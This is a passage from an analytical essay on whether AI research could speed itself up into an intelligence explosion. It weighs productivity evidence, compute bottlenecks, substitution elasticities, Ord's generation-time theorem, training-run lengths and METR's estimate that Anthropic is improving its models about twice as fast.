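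Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to automate many ordinary jobs before it fully automates research. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only six. The others included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that an AI able to do everything a researcher does could do most other jobs too.

These figures are weak evidence about AI research. AI researchers don't prepare tissue samples, and AI software has improved far faster than productivity in the wider economy, so past returns to research across the economy may be a poor guide. The order of automation so far also gives Erdil and Barnett little support. AI companies already use AI for much of their coding, while Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.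 But no company has fully automated its research, so Erdil and Barnett's prediction could still come true.

### What the productivity figures measure

Jason Furman, an economist and former White House adviser, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy. Spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing directly to American GDP. Including the stock market boom that came with the construction raises the estimate to about 0.6%.

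These figures measure the demand created by construction and rising share prices. They leave out anything AI does to make workers more productive, so they can't show that AI is nearly useless. Furman thinks productivity gains are starting to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Labour productivity has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s, according to Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity*. AI probably didn't start this acceleration, because it began when AI investment was still small. Carollo and colleagues also attribute it mostly to earlier changes. Industries that use more AI have seen somewhat larger improvements, but Syverson can't rule out chance.

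In a July article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, 冯 (2026) reported Furman's guess that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Furman thought perhaps 10% of firms had made large gains, most had not yet used AI at scale, and others had become less productive because they were paying people to work out how to use it. He expected productivity growth to reach about 2.5% a year, and rejected Silicon Valley forecasts of 10%.

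Such early losses could hide real progress. When a company pays staff to redesign its work around AI, national accounts usually include the cost but not the valuable new way of working, though they would count an office built by the same staff as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Syverson and two co-authors found that the first phase can last well over a decade for some technologies.

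Surveys are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, mostly involving subscriptions. Their summary, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), adds that measured gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived. Unmeasured investment and executives' optimism may each explain part of the difference.

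The productivity evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that better models don't quickly transform the economy, but it gives almost no information about a jump inside an AI company. A few thousand researchers could work several times as fast without visibly changing national productivity. In the same month that Furman found only small effects, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled.

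### An AI company can be its own first user

An intelligence explosion inside an AI company wouldn't have to wait for customers or regulators. The company can use a new model in its own research before releasing it, and it already has the code, records and experts needed to adapt the model to that work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks.

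*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a reply to Erdil and Barnett on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives further reasons to expect companies to automate AI research early. AI researchers are expensive, so replacing them is worthwhile even if the AI is expensive too. Their work is also lightly regulated and can succeed despite many mistakes. A researcher with one excellent idea and twenty bad ones may still make a major advance if someone can identify the good one, whereas a surgeon has to avoid nearly every serious error.

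The history of electricity partly supports this reply. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners reorganized them, and AI companies can reorganize around their own models sooner than hospitals can. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on LessWrong, argues more generally that gradual early effects don't show that later ones will be gradual.

This reply rebuts most of the adoption argument against a capability jump, but not the reliability argument. A company still has to recognize good research among its agents' results, and the agents were bad at that in the test by Kirgis and colleagues.

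### Predictions that could fail

These writers make several predictions that evidence could contradict.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| AI stays much weaker at open-ended research than at checkable tasks | Experts regularly accept agents' papers on questions the experts have studied themselves |
| General-purpose agents still need supervision in high-stakes work | Organizations safely leave such agents unsupervised at scale |
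| Productivity grows at rates seen with earlier technologies | Growth of 5–10% a year for several years |
| AI automates many ordinary jobs before it fully automates research | An AI company no longer needs human researchers while most other work has changed little |
| AI can't clearly beat trained people at forecasting political events | AI consistently beats teams of skilled forecasters who have simple automated tools |

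The predictions about open-ended research and the order of automation matter most for a capability jump. If a company fully automated its research while the rest of the economy had barely changed, Erdil and Barnett's prediction would be wrong, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that the economic effects take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to repeat their research test regularly with newer models, which could show within months whether the gap in research judgement is closing.

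## Whether computing power limits the speed-up

An AI company can use its own models as researchers without waiting for customers or regulators, but those models can't make chips. A promising training method may still fail, so the company has to test it, which uses computing power. If AI produces ideas faster than the company can test them, the extra ideas have to wait.

Waiting for computing power could limit the speed-up a great deal, because experiments already use most of the research compute, about 90% at OpenAI in 2024 according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. People who expect a software intelligence explosion mostly accept this, but they think a larger and better workforce would get more from the same chips by choosing experiments carefully, running smaller ones and stopping failures early. Skeptics answer that the workforce would still have to run large experiments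 at some point.

### How easily labour can replace compute

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how easily one input can replace another. It appears in the constant-elasticity production function:

research output = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experiment compute and L is labour, both relative to their starting levels, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function used earlier. When σ is above 1, output can grow without limit even if only one input grows, but when σ is below 1, the scarce input limits how large output can get.

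Suppose the weights are equal, the chips stay fixed and AI multiplies labour by ten. At σ = 0.5 the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8 times the old level. Even unlimited labour would remove only the second term, so output could at most double. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
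| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| No limit | 2 | 16 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

The exact value of σ matters for a capability jump, as does the often-debated question of whether it is above or below 1. At 0.8, the speed-up has a ceiling, but it is high enough to allow several years of software progress in one year.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive conditions for an explosion that depend on whether σ is above, equal to or below 1. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates on fixed chips when r is above 1, as in the growth equation. If σ is exactly 1, r is scaled by labour's share of the weight, so with equal weights r has to exceed 2. Epoch AI's estimate of r for image recognition, 1.4, meets the first condition but not the second. If σ is below 1, the loop can't keep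 accelerating unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find it implausible that ideas get easier to find, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ from what AI companies bought. A company minimising its research costs will shift towards whichever input becomes relatively cheaper. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies should have responded by greatly increasing compute per employee if compute easily replaces labour, and by increasing it very little if it doesn't.

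The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, meaning that each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6% more compute per employee. On this estimate, labour and compute replace each other easily, and a fixed supply of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

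The baseline treats an operation as equally useful to research in 2014 and 2024. But companies now train far larger models, and researchers may learn little about them from a test that was informative about a 2014 model. So in a second version Whitfill and Wu count near-frontier experiments instead of operations, dividing research compute by the compute used to train the leading models. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

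The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

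I would add a problem of direction.

Compute per employee rose throughout the period. Automated research would instead mean far more labour per chip, which has no precedent. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the results inconclusive.

The two versions show that the disagreement depends on how well small experiments predict full-scale results. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale predicts them reliably, a company can run a thousand useful tests with the computing power of one full-scale run. AI researchers who got better at such predictions would in effect increase the computing power available for experiments. Better algorithms wouldn't do the same, because they make the experiments and the leading model equally more efficient.

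Recent progress at Anthropic is a rough check on this limit. If the earlier calculation from METR's estimate is right, AI is making the company's software improve about 2.4 times as fast, which is above the ceiling of 2 for σ = 0.5 and equal weights. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) also interprets METR's report as showing no bottleneck so far. But the low end of METR's range implies a software speed-up of only about 1.4, which is below that ceiling. And if σ is 0.8, a company would not see any obvious sign of a limit yet.

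### Work that AI can't do

Chips aren't the only thing that could hold research back. Amdahl's law, originally a rule about computers with many processors, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job:

speed-up = 1/((1−p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. If AI does 95% of research 100 times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, research runs about 17 times as fast. Making the AI infinitely fast raises this only to 20 times. The σ = 0.5 column in the table above uses the same formula with p = 0.5, so waiting for experiments can be the slow part of research.

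Critics have used Amdahl's law to argue against *AI 2027*. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, and AI is far better than people at 190 of them but no help with the other ten. If each of those ten makes up at least 0.1% of the work, together they make up at least 1%, and research can't run more than 100 times as fast. The scenario requires it to run 250 and then 2,000 times as fast.

The scenario's defenders reply that its milestones already assume AI can do every part of the work. A superhuman AI researcher is by definition fast at the whole job, so even its weakest activities run much faster than before. This is a good answer to the arithmetic, but the disagreement is then about how long AI takes to learn the last ten activities. Speed may not help much with those, because an AI that chooses experiments badly will still do so at 30 times the speed. Poor judgement about experiments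 was the main weakness of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

The reply also does not address the limit set by the available chips. If a training run takes a week on a given set of chips, it will take that long whether a person or an AI designed it.

While automation is incomplete, these limits compound. In an example from *My picture of the present in AI*, engineers work 1.6 times as fast with AI, but overall AI progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain shrinks because engineering is only one part of research labour, labour is one input to better algorithms alongside experiment compute, and better algorithms supply perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

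### Efficiency and capability

Amdahl's law treats the automated share of tasks as fixed, but that share grows as AI improves. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, includes this growth in his model of the feedback loop. He defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much work a given amount of compute does on those tasks.

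Greater efficiency alone eventually stops speeding up research if AI can do only some of the tasks. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for half of the tasks and all the human researchers move to the other half. At Tadepalli's central value for substitution between tasks, 0.61, research speeds up at most 5.9-fold. With 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling is about 370-fold. If tasks couldn't replace one another at all, the ceilings would be 2-fold and 10-fold, as under Amdahl's law.

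The speed-up also stalls if AI becomes more capable but not more efficient. A company with 100 human researchers and enough chips to run AI equal to another 900 can't get more than 1,000 researchers' worth of work, however many tasks the AI learns. Each new ability spreads the same AI labor over more tasks. Running more AI workers on the same chips requires greater efficiency.

An explosion therefore needs a return above 1 on both efficiency and capability. The return on efficiency is similar to r, but applies to the cost of running AI. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. The estimate for capability is 3.45, based on METR's time horizons and the assumption that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

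When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The efficiency return was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations.

The capability estimate is probably too high. Its mix of short and long tasks comes from 96 tasks in METR's test suite, which METR chose to test models, not to represent researchers' work. The estimate also assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on its length.

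A bigger gap is that the model leaves out the compute used for experiments and includes only the chips that run AI researchers. If experiments had half the weight in research, as in the Cobb–Douglas example, the return on efficiency would fall to about 0.5 and the loop would slow down. The 49% figure therefore rests on the assumption that the compute objection fails.

Tadepalli finds that the growth rate of efficiency matters more than all the other inputs combined. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. One of the four estimates he pooled for this rate is only about 9% a year, because it counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale. Used alone, that estimate would put the return on efficiency at about 0.1.

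### Whether past gains depended on growing scale

That low figure comes from an earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern Transformer, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9.

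Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extending the trend to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 gives the following breakdown.

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Factor | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 | Yes |
| Balancing model size and training data better | 3.7 | Yes |
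| All the other improvements they counted | 2.6 | No |

The product is about 3,400, and 88% of it, measured logarithmically, depends on scale. Much of what looks like a decade of steady software progress may therefore be one idea from 2017 that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips wouldn't get that increase in value.

The choice of comparison can even make progress appear where there is none. If a company trains a larger model every year with the same modern design, its efficiency grows by 63% a year compared with an LSTM but stays at a factor of two compared with an ordinary Transformer.

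The scale of experiments also affects which improvements researchers find. An improvement that helps only large models shows little benefit in a small test, so a company short of experiment compute may discard it. This favours Whitfill and Wu's second version, in which research depends on near-frontier experiments.

The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are long extrapolations, and the results are sensitive to exactly how LSTMs improve with scale. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models. It also depends heavily on a single design change, which is little evidence for predicting the next one.

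Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependence lowers r but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies compare new algorithms with their own recent ones, not with a decade-old design. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should test the 2026 algorithms with 10^25 operations too. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, the real gain is 2.5-fold.

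Even this correction lowers r by about a quarter, which matters because the estimates are so close to 1. Forethought's median of 1.2 already includes a larger cut, from 3 to 1.7, to account for the lack of new hardware scales to explore. The correction matters most for estimates that don't include such a cut.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the finding as weak evidence against projecting past progress forward, and says it could support either side of the debate over a software intelligence explosion. It could support an explosion, for example, if compute has grown faster than researchers could explore what it makes possible. There might then be many undiscovered algorithms that work well at today's scale, and AI could find them without more chips.

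### What newer models add

Newer data suggest that software has been improving quickly, but they don't separate out the effect of scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The paper measures capability on an early form of the Epoch Capabilities Index, built from 38 benchmarks. To estimate how much capability extra compute adds when the software stays the same, it uses three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes trained by the same method. On the paper's scale, the leading models gained about 0.55 points a year, and roughly 0.3 points of that would have occurred without any growth in training compute.

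The sixfold estimate has a range from no improvement to fiftyfold, mostly because results differ between Llama generations. Ho and colleagues assume that software gains are the same at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. Their figure may therefore include gains from old ideas that became more valuable in larger training runs.

More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, whose co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. This includes models that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. If the models needed less compute than people thought, better software probably explains more of their abilities. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science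 officer, likewise attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithms.

These figures weaken the claim that progress requires ever larger training runs. They are much weaker evidence about how much compute experiments need, because a company can use an enormous amount of compute to find the method for a final run that needs fairly little. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A model can also learn from the outputs of a larger one, whose training compute isn't counted in the smaller model's total. Ho and colleagues left models trained this way out of their calculation for this reason.

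### Experiments that could measure the limit

The most direct test would give matched research teams different amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest assigning both at random, but note that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the number of AI agents instead of the number of people. At even lower cost, a company could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

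The survey would probably reveal little about σ. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling labour raises output 1.33 times at σ = 0.5, 1.41 times at σ = 1 and 1.46 times at σ = 2, and no manager can guess precisely enough to distinguish these. With ten times the labour, output rises 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 times respectively, and with a hundred times the labour the three cases are easy to tell apart. Companies can't hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but they can run a hundred times as many agents, so the version with AI labour looks affordable and the most useful.

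One team might get ten agents and another a thousand, with the same number of chips for experiments and the same goal, such as cutting the compute needed to reach a given prediction loss. Other pairs of teams would repeat the comparison with more chips. If the extra agents help much more when there are more chips, σ is low. The result would apply only to agents about as capable as those tested, since a model with better research judgement might waste fewer experiments.

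A policy could produce similar evidence by accident. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies limit research on new capabilities to 15% of their compute, compared with 64% in its example of a company today. Larsen and Dean, who helped write *AI 2027*, estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. If companies adopted the cap, the size of the slowdown would show how much their research depends on compute, although the cap would also reduce the compute available for running AI researchers.

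Companies could publish some of the missing evidence without running a new trial. Davidson asks them to report how much their latest algorithms improve on the previous ones with the same amount of training compute. Outsiders can make this comparison on small models, but the gains may differ in large ones, and only a few companies have enough chips to check.

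## How short each round of improvement can become

Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for each improvement to take effect. Its AI researchers must find a better method, use it to train a new model and test that model before it can help with the next improvement. The time each round takes is called its generation time, a term the philosopher Toby Ord borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he shows that generation time largely determines what kind of explosion is possible.

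The growth equation used earlier assumes that each gain speeds up research immediately, so improvement is continuous rather than in rounds. This is accurate enough when rounds are short. In audio feedback, for example, a microphone 30 metres from the speaker makes the volume climb in steps about a tenth of a second apart, which listeners often don't notice. A round of AI improvement can take months, so the assumption may be less accurate there.

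### Solomonoff's series

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered what would happen if AI did the research that makes computers better. In Ord's simplified version, computing speed doubles every two years until AI takes over. The first doubling after that still takes two years, but it makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

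2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The total never exceeds four, however many terms one adds. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years, and the graph of computing speed approaches a vertical line, called an asymptote, at the four-year mark. Mathematicians say the curve has a singularity there.

Solomonoff's own model was more gradual, because it started with people doing the research and added AI researchers on a fixed yearly budget. If that budget could buy a tenth of the capacity of the human computer science community at starting prices, computing power in the model became infinite after about 11 years. With ten times the budget, this took under five years. He didn't take the infinity literally, but he expected computing power to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

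Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. The table shows how many times faster computers become.

| Years after AI takes over | Doubling every two years | Each round half as long as the last | The same, with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | 5.7 | – | 512 |
| 6 | 8 | – | 8,192 |

The asymptote disappears, but growth is still extremely fast. Once rounds have shortened to three months, speed doubles four times a year instead of once every two years, so each year brings as many doublings as eight years did at the old pace.

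Growth could be faster still if later rounds more than doubled capability. Suppose capability A starts at 1 and each three-month round adds A². A reaches 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in the first year, and exceeds 3 million after one more round. In the continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A² with t measured in rounds, A reaches infinity at the end of the first three months.

### Ord's theorem

Let T_n be the length of round n and ΔA_n the capability it adds. Ord proves that capability goes to infinity at a finite date if and only if:

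ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n is infinite

For capability to pass every level before some fixed date, the round times must have a finite sum and the gains an infinite one. If the round times add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite sum, capability never rises by more than that sum, however many rounds there are. Together, the two conditions are enough, because infinitely many rounds then finish by a fixed date.

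Round times can shrink towards zero and still fail the first condition. For example, rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on would take infinitely long in total. Rounds of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 years and so on shrink fast enough to meet the condition, with a total of about 1.64 years.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. This never produces a singularity, but if the first round takes a year and A starts at 1, A passes 2,000 within two years and has 620 digits one round later. In another example, round n takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n. A does reach infinity after about a century, but in the first ten years it rises only from 1 to about 11. We therefore can't infer much about how fast growth will be over the next few years from whether it is singular.

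### Why a shrinking doubling time is not enough

Forecasters often look at doubling times, which combine the length of a round with the size of its gain:

doubling time = T_n / log₂(A_n/A_(n−1))

In the example where each three-month round adds A², the doubling times for the first five rounds are 91, 58, 33, 17 and 8 days. The doubling time falls because more doublings arrive together at the end of each round, but every round still takes three months. Adding up the doubling times, as in Solomonoff's series, would therefore wrongly predict a date when A becomes infinite.

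The same caution applies to the earlier calculation in which doubling times at r = 1.2 added up to seven and a half years, because it assumes that researchers benefit from each doubling immediately, however short the doublings become.

A measure can also reach infinity without capability doing so. Ord's example is the average time a system runs before making a mistake. If it becomes 100% reliable on some kind of task, that time becomes infinite, but the system may still be slow or unable to do other tasks. METR's time horizon is a similar measure. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks METR tests, but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. The accelerating time-horizon curve in *AI 2027* is therefore weaker grounds for inferring unlimited intelligence, though this doesn't weaken the forecast that AI will automate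 coding.

### Three kinds of growth

| Kind of growth | What happens to the growth rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | It stays constant | 10% every month |
| Faster than exponential, without a singularity | It eventually passes every fixed rate | 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third |
| Singular | It becomes infinite by a fixed date | Solomonoff's series with no minimum round |

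At a constant 10% a month, capability roughly triples in a year. With the rising rates in the second row, it grows about 310-fold but never becomes infinite.

The growth equation leaves out this middle kind. When AI does all the research on fixed chips, the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is exponential if p is exactly 1 and singular if p is even slightly above 1, which is the same condition as r above 1. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) calculated that, with k and the starting value both set to 1, the singularity arrives after 1/(p − 1) units of time, so p = 1.1 gives 10 units and p = 1.01 gives 100.

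Moravec had noticed how easily singularities appear in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). If knowledge grows at a rate set by computing power, and computing power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If computing power is proportional to the square of knowledge, growth is singular. In 2003 he found an equation in between:

dA/dt = A(1 + log A)

Its solution is exp(e^t − 1), an exponential of an exponential, which grows very fast but is finite at every date. Squaring the bracket makes the solution become infinite at a finite date again.

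In continuous equations, this middle kind of growth occurs only in a narrow range of cases, and a small change in the formula can rule it out. Ord shows that it becomes the normal case once rounds have a minimum length, because then even explosive gains can't produce a singularity. Although many people associate the inventor Ray Kurzweil with the word "singularity", he also considered this kind of growth more plausible because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

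A capability jump can happen without a singularity, or even faster-than-exponential growth. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as ten years at the earlier pace. Growth that slows down can also produce a jump if it starts fast enough, as in the earlier examples with r at 0.7. Ord's theorem is therefore an argument against infinite growth, which he doubts anyone in the field literally expects. It gives little reason to doubt a jump.

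Round length still matters for a jump because it determines how much each round must achieve. At the past pace, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years. To achieve that gain in one year, a company would need a 5.6-fold gain in each of four three-month rounds, or a 1.8-fold gain in each of twelve one-month rounds. The last two steps in *AI 2027* take about four months and two months, so three-month rounds would leave time for about one new model at most in each step. That model would have to be far better than the one that designed it, or the company would have to keep improving its models between full training runs.

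### What sets the minimum

A round of improvement includes more than the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the final run as the last step of a long process in which companies also run experiments, generate artificial training data and train models they never release.

Data could take longer to produce as AI improves. Developers now rely heavily on text, software and demonstrations made by people. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that this supply runs out above human level, so AI will have to make better data from scratch. It predicts that this will slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, since reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute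 GovAI, is more skeptical in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, because AI also needs data to learn how to do research.

Testing takes time too, and may take more as models do longer tasks. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had six days to do their research, and experts then had to review it. A company could test many copies at once, but it can't learn in an afternoon how a model performs over six days unless the model also works faster. Safety checks by people would add more time.

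Some rounds, such as fine-tuning, are much shorter. An AI can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds. But Ord expects these loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. An agent that keeps redesigning its own tools still has the same underlying model. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades, but other improvements to chips take months, and a software explosion needs no new chips.

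### Whether training runs can shrink

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, argue that training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it, because companies can use better algorithms to shorten training. Suppose a run takes two months and new algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. The company could use a factor of 3 to finish the next run in 20 days, and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. If it could repeat this forever, the runs would take 60 days, 20 days, 6.7 days and so on, for a total of 90 days.

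It can't do this forever, because every round needs another 30-fold gain. Forethought's estimate of 12 orders of magnitude of possible software progress leaves room for about eight such gains. Finding them also takes time. Eth and Davidson estimate that training efficiency has been doubling about every six months. At that pace, a 30-fold gain takes about two and a half years. At ten times that pace, it takes about three months, which is still longer than the original two-month run. They acknowledge that continually shortening the runs might prevent the loop from accelerating.

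Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but companies chose those training times when progress was slower. A company that wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait for better chips and algorithms and train for less time. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* calculates that the best length for a run is 1/g, where g is the rate at which chips and algorithms improve. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.4 a year, and runs longer than about 8.6 months aren't worthwhile. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the limit would be about one month. Faster progress would therefore give companies a strong reason to shorten their runs, although the formula doesn't show that a one-month run could produce the model they want.

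In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimated how much retraining delays acceleration. His rough median is that software must double five times before its pace of improvement doubles. Training must also become twice as fast to keep up, which takes a sixth doubling. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer. The effect is larger in extreme scenarios where one doubling would otherwise be enough, because retraining raises the requirement to two.

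That calculation assumes companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. In a second model, AI automates research suddenly, and software immediately improves about ten times as fast as in 2025 while training runs are still long. The table gives the number of months until software reaches infinity in this second model.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
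|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. If each training run takes 100 days, Davidson thinks the explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months, unless improvements that don't require retraining turn out to be large. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date in the model only because the AI is retrained continuously, with no minimum length for a round. With a minimum, there would be no such date, but much of the acceleration before it could remain.

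Ord thinks each round very likely has a minimum length. In that case, he suggests, progress might start as an exponential at human speed, then accelerate as AI shortened the rounds. Once the rounds could get no shorter, it would settle into a much faster exponential, and eventually level off as software approached its limits. A jump could happen during the acceleration or the fast exponential, depending mainly on how short the rounds become.

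Release dates don't show how long each round takes now, because a company can develop several models at once. OpenAI set a new record on Epoch AI's capability index in December 2025, another eight weeks later in February 2026, and a third four weeks after that in March, but it may have designed the March model before the February one could help. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

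## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Public release dates are a poor guide to how fast an AI company is progressing, because companies use some models internally before releasing them and never release others. The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic's internal records, which the company let METR examine from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up its research.

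Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. Over eleven weeks, the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the team neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. The team therefore depended on Anthropic's records of those models' performance.

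### The doubled pace

METR's public estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay estimates the new trend at about 29 points a year, which implies that the old one was about 15.

The real uncertainty is wider than this interval, which covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. One assumption is how the difficulty of tasks varies. The ability a model gains when its benchmark score rises from 90% to 95% depends on how hard the last few tasks are, which has to be assumed to calculate the index. Brinsa reports that other assumptions give an acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. This problem grows as models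 approach the maximum score on more benchmarks.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

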